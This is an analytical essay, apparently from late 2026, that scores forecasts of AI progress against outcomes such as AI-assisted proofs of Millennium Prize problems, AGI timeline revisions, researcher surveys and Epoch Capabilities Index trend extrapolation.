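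A year later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the six months before it the craziest in the history of mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

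Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that prediction markets gave low odds. In a later wave of LEAP, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. In August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

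Earlier forecasts on public websites were also too cautious, although their questions differ:

- A July 2025 snapshot of Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* has a 31% chance for the years 2025 to 2029.
- Another Metaculus question asks when anyone, human or machine, will solve the next problem. In November 2025 the median of its 61 forecasters was September 2031, according to the list of similar questions beside one by isinlor (2020).
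- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a stricter condition, that AI must work alone and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median was December 2033 in January 2025.

The median forecast for the last of these questions then moved in the wrong direction. By June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of December 2035, and the chance of a solution before 2030 had fallen from 39.3% to 26.5%. Only 14 people had forecast by the first date and 17 by the second, so a few individuals could have caused the change. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this question either, because Alpöge worked with the AI.

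#### How the fine print affects the scores

LEAP's forecasters may get a good score for 2027 anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution could therefore count by the end of 2027 only if it was published by the end of 2025. For this reason, Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

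Nobody published one in time, so the 2027 question should resolve No. The median expert's 10% will then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland's 2% will get 0.0004. Under these rules the experts' 10% was too high, even though they had greatly underestimated what AI would do in mathematics.

The 2030 forecasts may do worse. If the question resolves Yes, the median expert's forecast of about 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. A Yes isn't certain, because the two-year wait alone rules out a decision on either proof before late 2028. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem mathematicians had solved earlier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute won't award the prize for a computer check alone, since mathematicians must also understand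 the proof. If AI only assisted, a panel of five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

The same ambiguity affects the superforecasters' 10% forecast for another solution by the end of 2026. That forecast scores 0.81 if a verified proof counts, but 0.01 if the Clay Institute has to accept the proof first.

#### Who came closest

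Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. The longer estimate pointed to July 2026, two months before OpenAI's solution. He was wrong about which company would do it, but his timing was much closer than the median expert's. Mayland called the statement the biggest influence on his forecast and was surprised that other panellists hadn't given it more weight.

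This doesn't mean forecasters should generally trust company leaders. Hassabis had inside knowledge of one project. Many of his counterparts have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, but the LEAP panel mostly rejects those predictions, and nobody can score them yet. The Clay Institute's president also had an informed opinion, but was badly wrong in saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

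#### A wider count

The surprise extended beyond two famous problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is 16 times the pace of the previous record year, when four were solved, and more than the total for 1992 to 2025.

Extrapolating the old rate would not have predicted this, but forecasters had some warning. In early October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, and OpenAI reported solving 63% of them fully and another 27% in special cases. Even so, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) called the November proof a huge surprise.

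The surprise may have continued partly because the October results were little help in predicting whether any particular problem would be solved. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Someone who gave each problem a 6% chance of being solved would have been well calibrated, but could still have been astonished by the total if they hadn't calculated how many solutions to expect across all 4,000.

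### The bias of checking early

Several of these results come from checking forecasts before their deadlines, which tends to make forecasters look too cautious, as it did with the Metaculus date questions Dillon examined. A question about whether AI will do something by 31 December can resolve Yes at any time, but No only after the year ends, so every such question resolved by August has resolved Yes.

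Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 forecasts like Cotra's, 50 at 80% and 50 at 20%. By the end of the year, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second have happened. Suppose 60% of the successes in each group came by mid-August. An analyst who looked only at resolved questions then would find this:

| | Resolved by mid-August | All questions at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 100 |
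| Average forecast | 68% | 50% |
| Share that happened | 100% | 50% |

The forecaster made no systematic error, but the August column makes it look as if they seriously underestimated progress. Cotra avoided most of this distortion by reviewing all ten tasks, including those that AI hadn't done. Manifold's market on the time horizon is more prone to it, because a threshold can resolve Yes as soon as METR reports a higher figure, while thresholds that AI never reaches stay open until the end of the year.

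Questions about records have the same problem. The best score on a benchmark and the longest time horizon can only go up, so an early check can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. This applies to both of LEAP's short-run forecasts. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was too low, and more time can only increase the error. But the Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to these two questions because the results were striking, and other forecasts for 2026 may turn out to be accurate or too high but go unnoticed until then.

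Cotra also estimated the chances of four outcomes by the end of 2026: 10% that AI would almost fully automate AI research, 5% that it would outperform the best human expert in every field, 2.5% that it could survive and grow without people, and 0.5% that there would be an irreversible loss of control. Unless something dramatic happens in December, all four will resolve No. That will improve her average Brier score, but an August list of resolved forecasts could not have included them because they were still open.

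The simplest remedy is to wait for the deadline and score every question. An analyst who can't wait should compare the number of successes so far with the number the forecasts implied for the same date, as in the rough check of Cotra's ten tasks.

The surprise in mathematics is too large to be mainly a product of early checking, though selection has some effect there too. A panel that answers enough questions will sometimes give 10% to an event that happens. If it correctly gives 10% to each of 20 independent events, there is an 88% chance that at least one happens, and LEAP's organisers had asked about 70 questions by the thirteenth wave. The superforecasters' 10% for another Millennium problem is therefore weak evidence on its own. djbinder's count is stronger evidence because it covers all 100 problems on the list, including the 68 that nobody solved in those six months. But people chose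 to count mathematics problems after AI had begun to solve them, and a similar count of weddings organised by AI would have had a very different result.

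## Comparing repeated forecasts by the same people

The forecasts for 2022, 2025 and 2026 came from different crowds, so a change in accuracy could reflect who was forecasting. Following the same people, or the same publication, removes much of that problem, though the questions still change. Forecasters also learn, so their accuracy can hold steady while the field gets harder to predict. The people who stay in a panel may also differ from those who leave.

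### A publication that marks its own predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has one of the longest records. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks them as hits, partial hits or misses. With half credit for partial hits, the results are:

| Year of prediction | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
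|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 44% | 75% | 69% | 50% | 61% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

The 45% for 2025 is 14 points below the 59% for the previous seven years, but chance could easily explain the dip, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 14. The yearly scores also vary slightly less than luck alone would produce. If every prediction had the same chance of success in every year, scores from eight or nine predictions would typically differ from the average by about 15 points, whereas these differ by about 11.

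Counting only full hits makes 2025 look worse. Two of the ten predictions were full hits, compared with 31 of the earlier 59. So few would occur by chance only about 6% of the time. That is suggestive, but with eight years and two scoring methods to check, finding one bad year would not be surprising.

The 2025 score depends mostly on how five partial hits are counted. It would be 20% if they counted as misses and 70% if they counted as hits. The authors decide which predictions deserve partial credit, and they advise readers to be suspicious of such credit. To make cheating harder, they publish a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording.

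The authors also write new predictions every year without assigning probabilities. They aim for events that usually don't happen, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". If they choose bolder predictions as AI speeds up, their hit rate could stay at 60% even though they foresee more. The mix of topics also affects the hit rate. Up to the 2024 edition, they scored 75% on industry and 38% on investment, so replacing three industry predictions with three investment ones would lower the expected hit rate for a year of ten predictions by about 11 points.

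Many misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to export controls. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also failed at first and came true later. These forecasters tended to expect events too soon, unlike the crowds that forecast MATH and MMLU, who expected progress too late.

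### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate first programming and then AI research. The scenario contains dated numbers, so the forecasters can compare it with actual progress. They express the result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

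The value of AI companies gives a rough example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario has valuations reaching $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, so by this measure events moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

Revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario. In February 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's "takeoff", from fully automated programming to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), starts 21 months after publication and lasts all of 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

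The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. It comes from averages over categories of prediction, which ranged from 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. AI Futures Project prefers categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative about AI's abilities. One result also depends on which version of the forecast is graded. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of a published graph that contained an error.

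A multiplier below 1 also doesn't show that the authors were biased. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median predictions were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, suggests treating the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". If that was right, there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in the story.

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Progress may have sped up, but the estimates aren't directly comparable because the team had dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had predicted much faster progress than occurred. February's alternative averages of 75% and 84% were also already within the August range.

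### What a change of mind can reveal

Nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet, but people revise them, and the revisions contain some information. Forecasters who use everything they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who says 40% today and expects to say 60% next month already has a reason to say 60%. If p₁ is today's probability that something will happen by a fixed date and p₂ is next month's, then:

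expected value of p₂ = p₁

A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests bias, because the forecaster keeps underreacting to the same kind of news. Revisions that go back and forth may reflect real news or noise, and their size helps distinguish the two. When the equation above holds, the expected square of a revision equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), the uncertainty that no skill could remove from the Brier score.

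Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, and up to 80% again. The squared revisions add up to 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, more than the forecaster's initial uncertainty of 0.25, and the question is still open. A sensible forecaster might do this once, but someone who does it regularly is reacting to noise.

Changes in median dates need more careful interpretation than changes in probabilities. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance in each coming year has a median about six and a half years away. If a year passes without AGI or any other news, the median is still six and a half years away, so the date has moved a year later. A slow drift towards later dates can therefore be reasonable, but a steady drift towards earlier dates is harder to justify.

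### The dates from AI Futures Project

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects years of past estimates by two of the scenario's authors. They are Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest. Their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved like this:

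| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. His reasons also suggest he had been too cautious. He moved to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, and to 2032 partly because RE-Bench scores were higher than he expected. But he attributes the move to 2035, at least in part, to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, which is weaker evidence about AI.

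In 2025 both men's forecasts changed direction. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later in a year, far more than the passage of time could explain. Several newspapers made the change look different by comparing the old modal (most likely) year with a newer median. The mode can come well before the median when a forecaster gives some probability to very distant dates, so this comparison can show a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

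The forecasts then moved earlier again. For most of 2026 the team focused on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

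The April revision was based partly on new facts, such as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models, and partly on changes of judgement. For example, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The August dates explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Not all the forecasters had assumed this before, so a small part of the shift may be due to a change in the question.

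How much such revisions matter depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. In August, Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so moving his median by a year or two hardly contradicts his earlier view. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, so a similar change to his median matters much more.

#### The November update

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

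All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

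If METR's estimate is right, this was a serious forecasting error by people who already expected very fast progress. But the estimate is quite uncertain, because METR's range was wide. Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Those methods rely on much of the same evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support for the date than it appears.

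Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who changed their dates after the report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The reversal in opinion between 2025 and 2026 fits the idea that forecasters overreact as well as underreact. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 many people thought AI agents were too unreliable to use and were moving their AGI forecasts later. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had convinced tens of thousands of programmers of the opposite. Yet opinion changed much more than the pace of progress did, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had been rising at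 a faster rate since September 2024, and GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was exactly on trend.

The swing is defensible because steady progress on benchmarks can produce a sudden change in usefulness, and it was hard to know beforehand when that change would come. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in ten is nearly useless for a long project, while one that makes a mistake on one step in a thousand can finish it.

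### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents differ from wave to wave, so the surveys compare forecasts by the same type of person rather than by the same individuals. For 2023, AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

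Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the first three waves. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that they can do the same for every occupation. The dates by which researchers gave each a 50% chance were:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
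|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast in the first column moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in a little over one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, and a sensible group would change its forecast sharply after big news, so the jump can't show whether the researchers should have expected that news. The forecast in the second column moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which looks more like noise than steady bias.

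#### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation were 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Answers also differ with the form of the question. Half the respondents name the year by which an event will have a given probability of happening, and the other half give the probability that it will happen within a given number of years. In 2023 respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when asked the first way and in 34 years when asked the second way.

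That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. But every survey used both versions, so the wording distorts the forecast dates more than the change between surveys. In 2023, even the version that drew later dates gave a shorter wait than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

The calculation adds further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. These judgements matter most for full automation of labor. Questions that ask for a probability usually go no further than 50 years ahead, or 2073 for the 2023 survey. For respondents who answered these questions, a date like 2116 comes largely from the shape of the fitted curve.

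#### Checking the early milestones

The surveys also cover 39 narrower tasks. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if no lab chooses to. Between 2022 and 2023, predictions moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But since 2016, they had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks, so researchers as a group weren't steadily moving all their predictions earlier.

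In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). AI can almost certainly build the website already. Wiblin describes whole apps that Claude built in 10 or 20 hours of independent work from one short prompt, and Redwood Research's trials covered much larger software projects. AI can probably do the fine-tuning too, since it is also a programming task with results that are easy to check. We can't infer much about the forecasters' accuracy from either success, because a 50% chance by 2028 allows for success in 2026.

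Mathematics is more informative. Researchers gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem. AI had done both by November 2026, at least seven years before the dates by which researchers gave them a 50% chance. The tasks only had to be feasible, so the Clay Institute's waiting period doesn't affect this result. Results in mathematics can't show whether researchers were too cautious about the physical tasks on the list, such as folding laundry and wiring a house.

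The newer wave, from 2024, points the same way as the shift in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results under a headline calling advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Sarma and colleagues argue that similar shifts in surveys, markets and computing-based models reinforce one another. The agreement adds some support, but the people behind all three follow the same news, so they could all be overreacting to it.

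### Long-run questions in LEAP

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, comes closer to a true repeat because many of the same people answer again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also reported the change among the public:

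| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. This fits the earlier contests, where superforecasters started with lower expectations of AI and had to revise them more.

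But the average combines changes in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. That is roughly 40 people against 29, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in four. Two surveys also provide only one revision per person, which isn't enough to distinguish steady drift from a one-time response to nine months of news.

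In spring 2026 the panel also estimated when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The median expert's answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% several years later.

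The experts seem to have expected progress to slow sharply. Their median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but they gave only a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so these answers imply a doubling time of more than two years. Starting from METR's May result for Mythos, the horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027 even with a seven-month doubling time.

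The gap between the panel's forecasts and AI Futures Project's is now much larger than either group's revisions. The panel's answers from the spring imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of something similar before 2028. The definitions differ, and the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's next answers to the same question will show how much of the gap came from timing.

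## Testing trend extrapolation on capability measures

Forecasts of AI progress can fail because people judge badly or because progress departs from its past trend. One way to tell which is to check how well mechanically extending the trend would have predicted the same measures, since this method fails when the trend changes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, trend extrapolation did at least as well as the typical participant.

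### How Epoch AI tested for a change

In its April 2026 report on whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by hiding later data from them. For the ECI, the procedure works like this:

1. List the models that set a new record when they came out, and keep only those released by June 2024.
2. Fit each curve to their scores.
3. Use each curve to predict the scores of later models, and measure its error over the following six months. The error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily.
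4. Add the next record-setting model and repeat until the data run out.
5. Average the errors for each curve and compare them.

The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Two others were a line with at most one bend, placed where it best fit the data, and a pair of unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Epoch AI took logarithms of METR's time horizons before fitting the curves, so a straight line on that measure means that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate.

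On the three measures where progress sped up, the pair of lines had the smallest errors overall. It could capture both a one-off jump with the first reasoning models and their faster pace of improvement. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

The finding that progress had sped up survived several checks. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. It also removed data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

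The winning curve still benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could have fitted a hyperbola, but would have had no reason to add a second line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet. The test identifies the pattern AI followed after the fact, which is easier than predicting it.

On WeirdML V2, the coding test that showed no break, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on tasks with so few attempts and no outside tools. But the test windows for this measure started in January 2025, after the first reasoning models had come out. The forecasts therefore weren't tested across that change, and the result is weak evidence that nothing changed.

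Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

### Drawing a line through two scores

Anyone can try a simpler version of the test with ECI scores that Epoch AI calculated from data accessed on 1 September 2026. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of 3.0 points a year. At that rate, the score would have reached 132.5 in April 2025. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released that month, scored 147.1.

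Now take two reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, a rise of 14.8 points a year. The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came 306 days after GPT-5, so the prediction is:

150.0 + 14.8 × (306 ÷ 365) = 162.4

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Extrapolation failed badly across the change in method and then worked almost perfectly at a much faster pace.

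It didn't start working straight away, though. Someone who drew a line through the first two record-setting reasoning models, in December 2024, would have been wrong by 14 points in the other direction:

| Line drawn through | Points per year | Time ahead | Prediction | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 10 months | 132.5 | 147.1 (o3) | 14.6 too low |
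| o1-mini and o1 | 22.9 | 18 months | 176.5 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 14.0 too high |
| o1-mini and o3 | 17.6 | 14 months | 167.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.8 too high |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 14.8 | 10 months | 162.4 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 0.1 too low |

The second prediction also looked further ahead, which made its error larger. Even so, a break in the trend makes forecasting harder, because the old line no longer fits and for some months there are too few new scores to tell how steep the new one is.

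#### How much depends on the choice of points

A line through two points is only an illustration, and it's easy to choose good points after seeing the result. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers the prediction for June 2026 to 159.6, almost three points too low. But a line fitted to all six reasoning models that had set records by August 2025 gives about 162, so the success doesn't depend entirely on the choice of two points.

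The failure also doesn't depend much on which models the line is fitted to. A line fitted to all five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts 130.6 for April 2025, which is even worse. The most favourable choice is probably a line through Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicts 139.3, still nearly eight points too low. Few forecasters would have trusted that line, because the two models were released less than four months apart.

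Older data would have helped a little. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Adding 8 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score gives 136.6 for April 2025. However, Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

That analysis also put the break five months before the first reasoning model came out. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI dated a smaller speed-up, of 40%, to October 2024. The earlier date may come partly from the method, since a line that bends without a jump has to steepen early to reach the later scores. It may also mean that reasoning models weren't the only cause. Around the same time, developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computing before they answered.

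#### Scores that change later

Nobody could have drawn the first of these lines in June 2024, because the ECI didn't exist. Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-5 came out 14 months after that date. Epoch AI also fits all the benchmark results together, so adding a new benchmark can change an old model's score. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier version of the table, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

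Changes of this size can't explain a 15-point miss, but they make a match to within 0.1 points meaningless. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, so the model's true score could easily have been three points from the prediction.

#### Has progress become less regular?

Within each period, progress was fairly steady. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 were typically 1.1 points from their line, which is about one month of progress. The ten other models were typically 1.8 points from theirs, or more than three months of progress at their slower pace.

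So records have followed the trend more closely since the change than before it. This comparison overstates how well both lines predict, because Epoch AI fitted them to these same scores. The older scores are also less precise, and GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide. Still, these scores show no sign that progress became more erratic as it sped up. The large errors came from the change from one fairly regular period to another.

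The switch brought both a jump and a steeper slope. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By the time o3 came out seven months later, the steeper slope had added another 4.6 points. A forecaster who noticed the jump but assumed the old pace would resume would have missed about half of the change.

### Records since June 2026

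For a while after Claude Fable 5's release, AI seemed to be falling behind the trend. No model released from then until 13 August beat its score. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in late July. By mid-August, the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above Claude Fable 5's record, though the record was still within the line's 90% range.

Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee gave it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI later listed it at 169. Both scores were within the 90% range for every week from the end of August to early November. But the three-point difference equals two and a half months of progress, so an analyst could have described the same model as slightly behind or slightly ahead of schedule.

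Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored clearly above the trend line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174. The line predicted 167.9 for that day, and the top of its 90% range was about 173.9. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress, and none of the 13 earlier record-setting models was more than 2.2 points from the line.

The same model has also exceeded Ajeya Cotra's January forecast that the top score would be 169 at the end of 2026. That forecast was close to a simple extrapolation from Epoch AI's line, which gives 169.9 for 31 December. Cotra expected a gain of 15 points, but the gain has already reached 20.

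Some of the excess might come from a change in scoring. Epoch AI's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that produces a probability distribution for each model's score instead of a single best fit. Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, much less than the six-point gap.

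Very high benchmark scores cause a subtler problem. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. On the invented benchmark from earlier, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% by itself implies a capability of about 175. If Epoch AI had chosen 99% instead, a perfect score would imply a capability of about 163.

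A real ECI score depends on many benchmarks, and a model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to qualify. This limits the effect of perfect scores but doesn't remove it. Tim H (2026) warns in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the value used to replace a perfect score still matters. The best models get the most perfect scores, so the problem is likely to be worst for the newest record-holder.

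Bogaart and colleagues describe Fable 5.2's result as "just one data point". That is the right way to treat it for now, because one result in 20 should land above a well-calibrated 90% range.

### When two measures disagree

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, with the doubling time falling from a long-run average of about 210 days to 135 days in 2025. Steady doubling is already exponential growth, so a shorter doubling time is a change in the trend, like a steeper line on the ECI.

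The two trends are compatible. When Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is very close to the observed figure for 2025. The conversion works less well for earlier models. At 6 points a year, the horizon should have doubled about every 10 months, but it doubled every 6 or 7 months.

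Individual models can be much further from the conversion rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have practically the same ECI score, 150.0, but Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's. The mismatch was even clearer for its successor, Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI, two points below the trend, but its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, far above the trend.

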